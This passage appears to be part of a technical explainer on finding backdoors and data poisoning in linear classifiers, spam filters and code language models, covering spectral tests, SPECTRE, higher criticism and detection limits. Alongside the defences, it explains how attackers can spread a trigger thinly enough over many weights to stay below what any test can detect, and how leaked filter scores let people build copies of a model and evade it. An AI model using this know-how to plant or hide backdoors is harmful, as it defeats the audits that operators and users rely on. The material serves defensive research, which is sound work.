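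If the auditor has the training set, the examples that most influenced a decision can also reveal the attack. Cinà and colleagues listed the seven training images with the most influence on how a test image was classified. Many of the seven contained the trigger when the classifier was weakly regularised but not when it was strongly regularised, which suggests that strongly regularised classifiers relied less on the poison.

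In models with more than two classes, each class has its own list of weights, so an auditor can also compare the lists. Granziol and Flynn predicted that a trigger would produce very high weights specifically in the target class's list, and confirmed this with linear regression on the ten MNIST digits. An auditor can therefore look for features with heavy weight in only one list, although honest features can also be specific to one class.

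### A backdoor made of common values

*Backdoor attacks in federated learning with regression* (Simonov, 2024), a master's thesis at Delft, tested linear models that predict a number instead of a class. The data were the prices of 1,121 houses and the doses of warfarin, a blood thinner, given to 4,683 patients. The models used least squares without a penalty, so p/λ does not limit their weights.

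Each of Simonov's triggers combined ordinary ranges for, on average, 50 to 60 features, and each range included at least 87% of the records. Simonov left the features of the poisoned records unchanged and raised only the recorded price or dose, either to the highest value in the data or part of the way there. A plot of weights against the rarity of single features would help little here.

The defence divided the gap between each training record's recorded and predicted values by the expected size of that gap, and flagged the record if the result was above 3 or below −3. Simonov reports the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned records that were flagged with the share of flagged records that were poisoned. When the attack used the highest value, the score on the warfarin data was between 0.96 and 0.98 for poison fractions below 3%. It fell to 0.79 at 3.6% poison and 0.70 at 6.9%.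 On the house prices it stayed between 0.87 and 0.97. The thesis gives no separate false alarm rate, but an F1 score of 0.70 means that both shares were at least 54%.

More poison weakens the test because it pulls the predictions towards the false values and raises the average error that the test divides by. On the warfarin data, the average squared error rose from 0.011 to 0.025 between the lowest and highest poison fractions, so a record needed a gap about 1.5 times as large to cross the threshold.

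### Mail filters in use

Deployed mail filters have long had natural triggers. Virus Bulletin's *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (2006) explains that POPFile counted every repetition of a word, while its competitors SpamBayes and DSPAM counted a word once per message. Spammers could get their messages past POPFile by repeating a word.

Attackers can find such words without the weights file. In their Hotmail experiments, Lowd and Meek needed an average of 3,083 test messages to find a list of 59 words that would get half of the blocked spam past the naive Bayes filter. For logistic regression, 4,262 messages yielded a list of 20 words. The filters returned only "spam" or "not spam". *Adversarial Learning*, a companion paper by Lowd and Meek, gives efficient algorithms for learning enough about a linear classifier to attack it.

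Filters that reveal their scores make this easier. NIST's *CVE-2019-20634 Detail* (2020) records a weakness in Proofpoint Email Protection, a commercial filter that wrote its scores into email headers. An attacker could collect these scores, build a copy of the model, and use it to write malicious emails that the real filter would rate favourably. According to AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, researchers did this and got past the live system, which gave each word in an email a numerical score. INCIBE's *CVE-2019-20634* (2020), from Spain's cybersecurity institute, rates the severity as low, at 3.7 out of 10.

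None of these accounts mentions a planted weight. Removing the scores from the headers would make a filter like Proofpoint's harder to copy, but the words that lower an email's spam rating would still work for anyone who found them by trial and error.

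## Spectral tests on the training data

An auditor who has the training set can look for the poisoned examples directly instead of inspecting the weights. Spectral tests search each class for a direction in which its examples vary unusually much. They are named after the spectrum of a covariance matrix, which is the list of variances along its principal directions. Poisoned examples share a shift δ, which stretches the data in that direction. Training also puts weight along δ because the shift predicts the false label, so weight inspection can reveal the same direction.

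### The variance that poison adds

Take all training examples with one label. A share 1 − ε of them is clean, with mean μ and covariance Σ. The other examples, a share ε, are poisoned and have the same covariance but a mean of μ + δ. The mean of the whole group is then μ + εδ. On average, clean examples differ from it by −εδ and poisoned examples by (1 − ε)δ. These differences add

(1 − ε)·ε²δδᵀ + ε·(1 − ε)²δδᵀ = ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ

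to the covariance, where δδᵀ is the table of products of every pair of entries in δ. The covariance of the group is therefore Σ + ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ. Along the trigger, the variance rises by ε(1 − ε) times the squared length of δ. In perpendicular directions it stays the same.

Suppose half of the company's 100,000 training emails are labeled "not spam", including 20 scams that contain the word "zindrel". Then ε is 20/50,000, or 0.0004, and the trigger adds a variance of 0.0004 to one word. A word that appears in half of those emails has a variance of 0.25, about 600 times as much.

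These 20 emails contain the trigger, and they are also scams in a group of legitimate mail. The δ in the formula therefore includes the difference between an average scam and an average legitimate email. This makes the poisoned emails easier to find, but honest labelling mistakes and the clinics' orders for methotrexate differ from the group in the same way. An attacker who keeps the correct labels, as Severi and colleagues did with Android apps, avoids this extra difference.

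### The original algorithm

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) introduced the test for neural networks in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*. They applied it to representations, the numbers that one of the network's later layers computes for each input. The algorithm has seven steps.

1. Train a network on the whole training set, including any poison.
2. Group the examples by label and compute their representations.
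3. Subtract the group's mean from each representation.
4. Find the top singular vector v of each group, which is the direction in which the group varies most.
5. Score each example by the square of its component along v.
6. Remove the highest-scoring examples from every group. The number to remove is 1.5 times the largest number of examples the attacker could have poisoned.
7. Train a new network from scratch on the remaining examples.

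Tran and colleagues prove that the scores separate clean from poisoned examples if the squared distance between the two means is at least

6σ²/ε,

where σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either kind of example in any direction. Some cut-off then exists that fewer than a share ε of the clean examples exceed and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned examples miss. The proof starts from the added variance. Because ε is below one half, the condition makes this variance more than 3σ², so v has to point mostly along the shift and captures at least two thirds of its squared length. Few examples of either kind can then lie far from their own mean along v.

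The condition is strict. If 10% of a class is poisoned, the means must be at least 7.7σ apart, and if 1% is poisoned, they must be at least 24.5σ apart. For a finite training set, the guarantee requires a squared distance of 10σ²/ε and at least on the order of d·log(n)/ε examples.

The test worked well on CIFAR-10, which has 5,000 training images per class. Tran and colleagues added 250 or 500 mislabelled images that carried a small mark, such as a single coloured pixel. In the 16 runs in their main results, the poisoned networks put between 74% and 99.9% of marked test images in the attacker's class. The test removed every poisoned image in nine of these runs and left 57 of 250 in the worst run. After retraining, the attack success rate was within one percentage point of the rate for a network trained on clean data, and accuracy on ordinary images stayed between 92% and 93%. The test also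 worked when they merged cats and dogs into one more varied class.

The removal step discards a lot of clean data. If the attacker may have poisoned 500 images, the algorithm removes 750 from each of the ten classes. At least 7,000 of those 7,500 images are clean, which is 14% of all clean images.

When Tran and colleagues ran the test on the pixels instead of the representations, the signal was too weak to detect. They argue that a network trained on poisoned data amplifies the trigger because the trigger predicts the label so well. A linear model has no layer that could do this, so an auditor must work with the original features and find another way to make the trigger stand out.

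### What whitening repairs

Suppose 1% of a class is poisoned and the shift has length 5. The added variance is 0.01 × 0.99 × 25, or about 0.25. If clean examples have a variance of 0.01 along the trigger and 1 in every other direction, the total along the trigger is only 0.26. The top singular vector then points in another direction, and the scores can't be used to detect the poison. After whitening, the variance in the other directions is still 1, but the added variance along the trigger is about 25. Triggers are most effective in low-variance directions, where the unwhitened test is weakest.

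Without whitening, the test can increase the share of poisoned examples in the data. *Towards a Defense Against Federated Backdoor Attacks Under Continuous Training* (2022) constructs a case in which the poisoned examples lie near the centre of the clean ones along the top direction. The filter removes the examples at the extremes, which are all clean, and leaves the poisoned ones in place.

After whitening with the clean covariance, the variance along the trigger increases by

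ε(1 − ε)·δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

This is almost the same as the product that determines an attack's success in Seddik and Seddik's formula for linear classifiers, which is the poison fraction times δᵀΣ⁻¹δ. With 1% poison, the earlier example's trigger of 20 standard deviations adds a variance of about 4 to whitened data, where the clean variance is 1. Under their assumptions, an attacker can't reduce this added variance without also weakening the attack.

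The auditor needs the clean covariance, but the training set contains poison. Whitening the data with their own covariance doesn't help, because it makes the variance exactly 1 in every direction, including the trigger's. The top direction is then arbitrary, as noted in the 2022 paper.

### SPECTRE

SPECTRE, a defence designed by Hayase, Kong and colleagues in 2021, estimates the clean covariance from poisoned data. It uses a robust estimator, whose result changes little when a small share of the data is corrupt. The estimator has a guarantee only if the clean data are Gaussian and the number of examples is at least of the order of d²/ε², where d is the number of dimensions and ε is the corrupt share. A CIFAR-10 class has only 5,000 images, but their representations have 4,096 dimensions, so d² alone is about 17 million.

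SPECTRE first reduces the representations to the k directions in which they vary most. It then estimates the mean and covariance of the clean data and uses them to whiten the representations. Each example's score is a compromise between its total distance from the centre and its distance along the top direction, because total distance works poorly when the poison lies in only a few directions and a single direction can miss poison that spreads over several.

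A small k can leave out the trigger, and a large k makes the covariance estimate unreliable. The defence removed 77% of the poison on average with k fixed at 20, and 87% with k fixed at 100, but almost none in the worst cases. SPECTRE tries many values of k and keeps the one that gives the highest average score after whitening. This raised the average removed to 98% and the worst case to 87%. SPECTRE also uses this average score to identify the class the attacker targeted, so it only has to remove examples from that class.

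The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after retraining. The attacker labelled pictures of trucks as deer.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | No defence | Original spectral test | SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| one pixel | 500 | 94.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| one pixel | 250 | 89.0% | 88.0% | 0.1% |
| one pixel | 125 | 62.7% | 83.4% | 0.0% |
| three pixels, one in each third of the poisoned images | 500 | 99.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |
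| periodic pattern | 500 | 97.5% | 97.6% | 0.4% |

With 125 poisoned images, the original test removed clean images instead of poisoned ones, which made the attack more successful. The test also failed with 250, whereas Tran and colleagues removed most or all of the poison at that level. The classes and triggers differed, so the test's success seems to depend heavily on the particular attack.

Whitening and robust estimation both helped SPECTRE find poisoned images. With a one-pixel trigger and 125 poisoned images, it found 124. Without whitening it found none, and when whitening used the ordinary covariance instead of a robust estimate, it found 51. It probably still found some with the ordinary covariance because the score also takes total distance into account. Like the original test, SPECTRE needs an estimate of the number of poisoned examples to decide how many to remove.

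### How small a trace can be

Even with perfect whitening, a finite sample of clean data appears to vary more in some directions than in others. Baik and Silverstein (2004), in *Eigenvalues of Large Sample Covariance Matrices of Spiked Population Models*, calculated how large this effect is when d and n are both large. If the true variance is 1 in every direction, the largest variance in the sample approaches

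(1 + √(d/n))².

With 1,000 features and 2,000 examples, this is 2.91. Now suppose the true variance in one direction is 1 + β. As long as β is at most √(d/n), here 0.71, the largest sample variance still approaches 2.91, as if β were zero. Above that threshold it approaches

1 + β + (d/n)(1 + β)/β.

In one of Baik and Silverstein's simulations with these dimensions, a true variance of 4 produced a sample value of 4.59, close to the predicted 4.67. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) calls the threshold the BBP phase transition, after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché.

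With the earlier shift of length 5 and 1% poison, β is 0.25 if the clean variance along the trigger is 1. The largest sample variance is then 2.91 with or without the poison, and would not rise until the attacker poisoned about 2.9% of the class. If the clean variance along the trigger is 0.01, whitening raises β to 24.75, and the largest sample variance is about 26.3.

Reducing the number of dimensions helps because it lowers the threshold. For a CIFAR-10 class with 4,096 dimensions and 5,000 images, √(d/n) is 0.91, so a trigger in 1% of the images must have a size of at least 9.6 clean standard deviations to show. If the auditor keeps only 50 dimensions and the trigger lies within them, 3.2 standard deviations are enough. Collecting more data helps more slowly, since halving the threshold takes four times as many examples. *Fluctuations of sample eigenvalues in a spiked covariance model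 with Haar-rotated spikes* (2026) notes that in the classical model, the threshold disappears when d/n tends to zero.

An auditor who already has a direction to test can detect much fainter traces. With 2,000 normally distributed examples, the sampling error of the variance in a single direction is about 0.03, so an added variance of 0.25 is easy to detect. The auditor can check the spam filter for one-word triggers by comparing each word's frequency in the training set with its frequency in trusted mail. The spectral test is more useful for combinations of words, which are too numerous to check one by one.

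Rare words also fit the theory badly. After rescaling to a variance of 1, a word found in 0.04% of emails has a value of about 50 in those emails and almost zero in all others, so a few chance occurrences can produce a large variance. If the vocabulary has 5,000 ordinary words this rare, about 90 will be missing from a clean sample of 10,000 legitimate emails, and whitening with that sample would make them stand out as much as "zindrel" does.

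### Evaluations since 2025

Tamang (2026), in *Fusing Spectral Signatures and Activation Clustering for Backdoor Detection*, tested the original scores on chest X-rays and CIFAR-10. The trigger was a white square three pixels wide, and it worked on at least 91% of test images at every poison level. Tamang measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a random poisoned image ranks above a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance. The last column of the table gives the AUROC of a test that ranks every poisoned image at the top of its class. This AUROC is below 1 because Tamang ranked images within each class, so clean images rank at the top of every unpoisoned class.

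| Images | Poison in whole set | Poison in target class | Measured AUROC | Highest possible AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 1% | 4% | 0.986 | 0.986 |
| X-rays | 5% | 16% | 0.940 | 0.941 |
| X-rays | 10% | 28% | 0.894 | 0.900 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1% | 9% | 0.934 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5% | 33% | 0.811 | 0.851 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10% | 50% | 0.545 | 0.778 |

On the X-rays, the scores were nearly perfect within the target class, and the falling AUROC comes almost entirely from the ranking method. On CIFAR-10, the scores worked well at 1% and 5% but failed at 10%. Tamang doesn't explain this failure, but the covariance derivation suggests a cause. When half of a class is poisoned, clean and poisoned examples lie δ/2 from the mean on opposite sides, so squaring the distances gives both the same score.

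A second detector failed at the same point, so combining the two didn't help. The second detector split each class into two clusters and flagged the smaller one if it made up at most 35% of the class.

The settings of a spectral test can matter as much as the amount of poison. In *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection*, Le, Le-Cong and colleagues (2026) attacked language models that summarise computer code, using triggers that were either renamed variables or pieces of code that do nothing. They tried 28 settings against each of nine attacks and measured how often the attack still worked after they removed the flagged examples and retrained the model. The usual setting, with ten singular vectors, was not the best against six of the nine attacks.

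The best settings lowered the attack success rate by an average of 41.67 percentage points in those six cases. Both settings stopped the attack completely in one case, so the average over the other five is 50 points. The largest drop was from 100% to 4.3%, for randomly generated dead code in 5% of the training data. With 10% of the data poisoned, the best setting against the same trigger still left a success rate of 99%.

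The number of singular vectors made the biggest difference when there was little poison. At 1% poison, attacks succeeded 98% of the time on average when the test used one to three vectors and 11% of the time when it used ten or more. This fits the formula for the added variance, because less poison adds less variance and the trigger ranks lower among the principal directions. At 5% and 10%, fewer vectors did slightly better, but within the margin of error. Removing 15% of the data instead of 10% reduced average attack success from 78% to 67%. With a fixed trigger at 10% poison and the best setting for each model, the attack succeeded 42% of the time when the representations came from CodeBERT and 100% of the time when they came from CodeT5.

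A defender can't choose settings this way, because measuring attack success requires the trigger. Researchers often use recall instead, which is the share of poisoned examples that the test removes. Le and colleagues found that recall was a poor predictor of a successful defence, with a rank correlation of 0.31, compared with 0.76 for the share of the remaining data that is clean. In their experiments, 1% poison was enough for an attack success rate of 100%, so a test can remove most of the poison and still leave a working backdoor. But calculating recall or the clean share requires knowing which examples are poisoned.

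*Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks* (2026) found the same problem in a system that recognises spoken commands. The spectral test removed 70% of the poisoned recordings and 43% of the clean ones, so the ratio of poison to clean data fell by only about half, and the attack still succeeded 99.5% of the time.

According to *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, methods that start without verified examples tend to discard large amounts of clean data. The paper also cites tests of five defences that rely on verified examples, all of which failed when less than 1% of the supposedly clean examples were poisoned. An auditor who whitens with trusted mail should therefore check that mail carefully.

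Poison without a trigger is even harder to detect. *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) studied models that write code from a description. The attack replaced secure code in the training data with insecure code and left the descriptions unchanged. The spectral test did not separate the poisoned examples from the clean ones. It uses representations of the descriptions, which contain no common shift, so the term ε(1 − ε)δδᵀ adds nothing to their covariance.

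### Edited models and missing data

Spectral tests on the training data can't detect a trigger that an attacker adds by changing the weight on "zindrel" directly in the model file, because the training emails stay the same. The poisoned share ε is zero, and the highest scores go to unusual but unpoisoned emails. A clean result is also weak evidence if the vendor trained the model on different data from what it supplied. The auditor can check for this by retraining on the supplied data and comparing the weights.

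If the vendor withholds the data, the auditor has no examples to score. For a neural network, the auditor can instead examine the spectrum of its weight changes.

In federated learning, many participants train a shared model without revealing their data, so the central server cannot run a spectral test on the examples. *SCRUB-FL* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian et al., 2026) has the participants run the test themselves. Each participant trains a small generator to imitate the examples that look suspicious and sends it to the server. The server combines these generators, produces artificial suspicious examples and trains the shared model to stop linking them to any class. In experiments with up to 40% malicious participants, this reduced attack success to as little as 3.88%. However, the method assumes that attackers run the test honestly on their own poisoned data.

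## Triggers spread over many small weights

The lower bound M/(kB) on a trigger's largest weight shrinks as the number of features k grows. Suppose the company's vocabulary has grown to a million words, including names, order numbers and misspellings. An attacker with write access picks 1,000 of them at random and shifts each weight by 0.005 towards "not spam". The score of a scam that contains all 1,000 words moves 5 points towards "not spam", though no weight has changed by more than 0.005. The words don't have to be rare. If each occurred independently in 1% of emails, the change in clean emails' scores would have a standard deviation of only about 0.016.

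An auditor can notice the edit only if it stands out from the variation among honest weights. Because training data are limited, even useless words get small random weights, which create the noise floor in trained models. A simple model leaves out the weights that help to classify mail and treats all d honest weights as independent draws from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. With σ = 0.01, the attacker has shifted each chosen weight by half a standard deviation. Below, a positive weight favours the attacker's class.

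### Three tests for a shift

An auditor can compare the largest weight with the largest that noise would produce, which is about

σ√(2 ln d).

For a million weights, this is 0.053, slightly above the typical maximum of 0.049. The test easily finds a weight like the one on "zindrel" but is nearly useless against shifts of 0.005. Even with the best threshold, it flags tampered filters less than half a percentage point more often than clean ones.

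Adding up all the weights works better. The sum of a million untampered weights has a standard deviation of σ√d, or 10, and the attacker's edit adds 5 to it. A threshold of 2.5 flags 60% of tampered filters and 40% of untampered ones. But if a trigger can raise some features and lower others, as it can in an image, the attacker can plant positive and negative shifts that cancel in the sum. The auditor then has to add up the squares of the weights instead, and the edit changes that total by only 0.18 standard deviations.

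Higher criticism looks for a surplus of moderately large weights. Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, developed it from a story by the statistician John Tukey. A young psychologist runs 250 tests and is proud that 11 are significant at the 5% level, until a senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the surplus in standard deviations, and Donoho and Jin take the largest surplus over many significance levels α:

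HC = max over α of √d × (share of weights significant at level α − α) / √(α(1 − α)).

A weight is significant at level α if noise would produce one at least as large with a probability of α or less.

Donoho and Jin (2014), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, simulated a million values and shifted 1,000 of them by two standard deviations. In 100 repetitions, the scores with and without the shift were well separated. In the spam filter, this would mean shifting 1,000 word weights by 0.02 each, which makes a trigger worth 20 points. Noise alone puts about 233 of the million weights above 0.035. The shifted words add about 67, which is 4.4 times the standard deviation of the noise count. With shifts of 0.005, the expected surplus is below half a standard deviation at every cut-off.

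### The detection boundary

The shift size needed for detection depends on how many weights the attacker shifts. Suppose the attacker shifts k = d^(1−β) weights by σ√(2r ln d) each. A larger β means fewer shifted weights, and a larger r means a larger shift.

Ingster (1998), in *Some problems of hypothesis testing leading to infinitely divisible distributions*, studied this kind of problem, and Donoho and Jin express Ingster's results as a boundary:

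- ρ(β) = β − 1/2 if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- ρ(β) = (1 − √(1 − β))² if β is between 3/4 and 1.

As d grows, the best test's error rates go to zero if r is above ρ(β), but the test becomes no better than guessing if r is below it.

That best test requires knowing k and the size of the shift. Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism succeeds everywhere above the boundary without this knowledge. The largest-weight test succeeds everywhere above the boundary only when β is at least 3/4. Ingster's *Minimax detection of a signal for l_q^n-balls with l_p^n-balls removed* likewise proves that, for shifts of either sign, looking at the largest absolute value is enough if the shifts are rare.

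With a million weights, this suggests using the largest-weight test for up to about 32 planted weights and higher criticism for 32 to 1,000. Above 1,000, the sum test is close to the best possible if all the shifts have the same sign.

The example with 1,000 words is at the edge of the theory, where β = 1/2 and ρ(β) = 0. The boundary there implies that any fixed r above zero, including the example's 0.009, is detectable once there are enough weights. A million weights are far too few for that, so the auditor needs a detection limit that holds for a given number of weights.

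### What no test can do with a million weights

Addario-Berry, Broutin and colleagues (2009), in *On combinatorial testing problems*, give such a limit. Let μ be the shift in standard deviations. If the attacker picks the k weights at random, then for every possible test

hit rate − false-alarm rate ≤ ½√(E[exp(μ²Z)] − 1),

where E stands for the average and Z is the number of weights that two independent random choices have in common. The less two choices overlap, the harder it is to tell an average tampered model from an honest one.

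For sets of k weights, the average inside the root is at most (1 + (exp(μ²) − 1)k/d)^k. With μ = 0.5, k = 1,000 and d = 1,000,000, this bound is 1.33, so no test's hit rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than about 0.29. Under a normal approximation, the best achievable difference is about 0.21, and the sum test achieves 0.20.

The auditor can do much better if the attacker's choice of words follows a pattern. Suppose the auditor has sorted the vocabulary into 1,000 topics of 1,000 words each, and the attacker used exactly one topic. The honest weights of a topic add up to zero on average, with a standard deviation of 0.32, so a surplus of 5 is about 16 standard deviations. Addario-Berry and colleagues prove a bound for the largest group total that puts the sum of the false-alarm and miss rates below 1%. An attacker can avoid this by choosing unrelated words, but they would make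 the scam look odd.

### Stronger triggers that nobody planted

Spreading the trigger gains the attacker less than it seems, because the honest weights already allow a stronger one. Of a million weights drawn from the honest bell curve, about 1,000 exceed 3.09 standard deviations. These average 3.37 standard deviations and add up to about 34. Anyone who can read the model can sort the weights and use the words with the largest ones as a trigger nearly seven times as strong as the planted one. Only about five of the 1,000 planted words would have weights among the tampered filter's 1,000 largest.

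Neither Ingster nor Donoho and Jin compare planted triggers with natural ones, so the following calculation is new and unpublished. It assumes the same independent, normal noise. When k = d^(1−β), the smallest of the k largest honest weights is about σ√(2β ln d) for large d. Below the boundary, a planted shift is at most σ√(2ρ(β) ln d), which is smaller because ρ(β) is always less than β. This is immediate where ρ(β) = β − 1/2. In the other range, with s = √(1 − β), ρ(β) = (1 − s)(1 − s), which is less than β = (1 − s)(1 + s) because s is positive.

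Along the boundary, the ratio of the planted shift to this honest weight is √(ρ(β)/β). It rises from 0 at β = 1/2 to 0.58 at β = 3/4, and approaches 1 only when the attacker plants very few weights. So in the limit of large d, an undetectable trigger on k features is always weaker than the best natural trigger on k features.

The table shows the same comparison for a million weights with σ = 0.01. The second column gives a shift small enough that, by the limit of Addario-Berry and colleagues, no test's hit rate exceeds its false-alarm rate by more than 0.3.

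| Planted weights | Hidden shift per weight | Hidden trigger's gain | Sum of the same number of largest honest weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 | 0.049 |
| 10 | 0.028 | 0.28 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.019 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.0052 | 5.2 | 34 |
| 10,000 | 0.00055 | 5.5 | 267 |

The hidden gain barely increases beyond 1,000 words. The sum test detects the total shift however thinly the attacker spreads it, so the gain can't much exceed σ√d without becoming noticeable. A planted trigger as strong as the natural 1,000-word trigger would move the sum by 3.4 standard deviations, and the sum test would have false-alarm and miss rates of about 5% each.

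An attacker who can edit the model file can usually read it too, and so has little reason to plant a diffuse trigger. A planted trigger is more useful to someone who can poison the training data but never sees the weights. It can also outlast a natural trigger. If the company retrains on fresh mail, the noise changes, and the 1,000 words that used to have the largest weights now have weights that add up to roughly zero, give or take 0.3. Poison that stays in the training set would shift the weights again.

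### Adversarial examples as natural diffuse triggers

Research on adversarial examples, inputs changed slightly to make a model misclassify them, had already shown that the effects of small weights can add up. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that such examples exist because models behave too linearly. In a linear model, changing each feature by at most ε can shift the score by up to ε‖w‖₁. Adding features increases this maximum shift, even though no single feature changes by more than ε.

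The average honest weight in the million-word model has size 0.008, so ‖w‖₁ is about 8,000. If the features could take any value, changing each by 0.001 in the direction of its weight's sign would move the score by about 8, while changes of the same size in random directions would typically move it by only 0.01. Goodfellow and colleagues call this effect "accidental steganography", because a faint signal that matches the model's weights moves the score more than much larger signals that do not.

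"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" reports a test of logistic regression on handwritten threes and sevens. The model misclassified 1.6% of ordinary images, but 99% after every pixel was changed by 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. The added pattern did not look related to threes and sevens to a human observer. The change is visible, but people can still read the digits.

This linear explanation is exact for a linear classifier, but its extension to deep networks is disputed. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) described it as generally accepted at the time. The explanation assumes that a network is roughly linear around each input, but *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks were less linear in adversarial directions than in random ones. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*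 (2025) attributes adversarial examples to interference between features, which occurs because networks represent more features than they have dimensions.

### Sparse and dense inputs

A trigger spread over many weights is harder to find in the model, but it needs many added words, which makes it more noticeable in an email. Adding 1,000 words to a 200-word scam makes it six times as long, whereas the one-word trigger "zindrel" adds a single word. Length normalisation would also cut the planted shifts' contribution from 5 points to 5/√1,200, or about 0.14.

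Demontis and colleagues explain that an attacker who edits text usually wants to change as few words as possible, while one who edits an image may prefer to change many pixels slightly. They altered a handwritten nine until linear classifiers read it as an eight. Changes spread over many pixels blurred the digit slightly, while changes concentrated in a few pixels left obvious marks. The ordinary squared penalty protected classifiers against the spread-out changes better than their penalty on the largest weight did.

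Consider a classifier for grey images of 1,000 by 1,000 pixels, with the same million honest weights. An attacker shifts each weight up or down by 0.00027 in a random pattern, and the trigger shifts each pixel by one grey level out of 255 in the same pattern, which is practically invisible. The argument behind the limit of Addario-Berry and colleagues also applies to random signs, and it implies that the difference between a detector's hit rate and false-alarm rate is below 0.28. However, the planted pattern moves the score by only about 1, while changing each pixel by one grey level according to the signs of the honest weights moves it by 31.

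Natural images are sparse in a suitable representation, meaning that a few coefficients describe most of the picture. Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2018) used this in *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* to weaken attacks that change every pixel slightly. Their defence reduces each image to a sparse form before passing it to a linear classifier, and they tested it on handwritten digits.

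### A cap on the number of nonzero weights

A trigger can't use more features than the model has nonzero weights. If the company caps the model at 200 nonzero weights, a 1,000-word trigger is impossible. A gain of 5 requires an average weight of 0.025 if the trigger uses all 200 words, and a larger average if it uses fewer. The cap also removes the noise from all other words' weights. An attacker who adds 0.005 to 1,000 words that should have zero weight leaves 1,000 extra nonzero weights, which an auditor can find by counting.

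Large models can often do without most of their features. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* ran the Android malware detector Drebin on its data and found more than a million features. It kept only the 10,000 that best separated malware from harmless apps, without significantly affecting accuracy. The hidden gain is proportional to σ√d, so cutting a million noisy weights to 10,000 would reduce it from about 5.5 to 0.55 if σ stayed the same. But a model with fewer features may give each a larger weight, and if σ grew tenfold, the attacker could hide as much as before.

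The cap therefore rules out triggers spread very thinly over many weights, but it doesn't limit the effect of a few large weights. Demontis and colleagues tried to control both with a penalty that combines the sum of the weights' absolute values with the size of the largest weight. In their tests on spam and malicious PDF files, this penalty produced much sparser classifiers than a penalty on the largest weight alone, and the classifiers still resisted attack reasonably well.

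### Correlated and heavy-tailed weights

The weights of a model without a trigger are not independent, and even slight correlation can make the sum test fail. If every pair of the million weights had a correlation of 0.001, the standard deviation of their sum would rise from 10 to 316, and a shift of 5 would be far too small to detect. Subtracting the average weight removes the shared variation, but it also removes the shift in the total that the sum test is meant to detect.

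Correlation can also help an auditor who knows its structure. According to *Innovated higher criticism for detecting sparse signals in correlated noise* (2009), standard higher criticism performs poorly because it largely ignores correlations. The innovated version first transforms the data to use them. For weights fitted by least squares without a penalty, multiplying the weights by Σ^½ makes their noise uncorrelated. Few emails contain only one of the words "Hong" and "Kong", so the noise in their weights is mostly in the difference between the two. A planted shift in the sum of these weights is therefore easier to detect than one in their difference.

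Large weights may also be more common than a normal distribution predicts. If the weights followed a double exponential distribution with the same σ, about 425 of a million honest weights would exceed 0.05, compared with fewer than one under the normal distribution. In that case, an auditor who assumed normal noise would conclude that nearly every honest filter had a backdoor.

The p-value can depend heavily on the noise model. Donoho and Jin applied higher criticism to the activity of 3,571 genes in two types of leukaemia. The p-value was about 0.00005 when they assumed normal noise, but about 0.01 when they estimated the noise by shuffling the data. An auditor can estimate noise in a similar way by retraining on random halves of trusted mail.

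Heavy tails also change which test works best. For the double exponential and distributions with heavier tails, Donoho and Jin prove that higher criticism still succeeds everywhere above the boundary, while the largest-weight test fails in part of that region for every β between 1/2 and 1. With the shift scaled to suit each distribution, the boundary becomes 2β − 1, which is still less than β, so natural triggers remain stronger than undetectable planted ones. In the double exponential case, the 1,000 largest honest weights add up to about 51 instead of 34.

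## When the features are learned or embedded

Up to this point, every weight has belonged to a known feature, such as a word or a pixel. Many classifiers compute their own features instead. An encoder φ turns the input into a list of numbers, and a linear layer called the read-out weighs them:

score(x) = w·φ(x) + b.

The read-out is an ordinary linear classifier, but the attacker changes the email, not the encoder's output. A trigger now changes the score by

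w·(φ(x + δ) − φ(x)),

which usually depends on the email, so the first premise of the basic argument fails. The M/(kB) bound still holds if k and B describe the changes in the encoder's features. However, one added word can change all of those features, and by large amounts.

The fourth premise fails too. Suppose an encoder has a feature for emails that look like invoices. The company receives thousands of genuine invoices, so training without tampering gives the feature a weight of −6. If someone alters the encoder so that "zindrel" also activates this feature, the word lowers an email's score by six points. The feature is common and the read-out is the same as in a clean filter, so the auditor has to inspect the encoder as well. Some encoders are much easier to inspect than others.

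### Averaged word embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers, perhaps 100 of them, that represents a word. A simple encoder looks up the embedding E of each word in the email and takes the average. For an email of m words, the score is

w·(E₁ + … + Eₘ)/m + b = (w·E₁ + … + w·Eₘ)/m + b.

Each word therefore has a fixed effective weight, w·E. An auditor can calculate all 50,000 of them with five million multiplications, then sort them and plot them against activation rates as before. If the encoder gives "zindrel" and "invoice" similar embeddings, the auditor can see that a nonsense word has about the same effective weight as a common business term.

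Averaging also makes a one-word trigger easy to spot. If b is zero and a 200-word email scores 4.5, the effective weights of its words add up to 900. Adding one word can bring the score below zero only if that word's effective weight is below −900, which is 200 times the size of the email's average effective weight.

An attacker who can change the read-out but not the embeddings has trouble targeting one word. Suppose the embeddings have length 1 and point in random directions. Changing the read-out to lower the effective weight of "zindrel" by W also changes every other word's weight, typically by W/10. Averaged over a 200-word email, these side effects have a standard deviation of about W/141, while one "zindrel" lowers the score by only about W/200. The change would therefore typically shift the scores of ordinary emails by more than "zindrel" lowers the spammer's. Changing the embedding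 of "zindrel" affects no other word, so an auditor should expect the tampering to be in the embedding.

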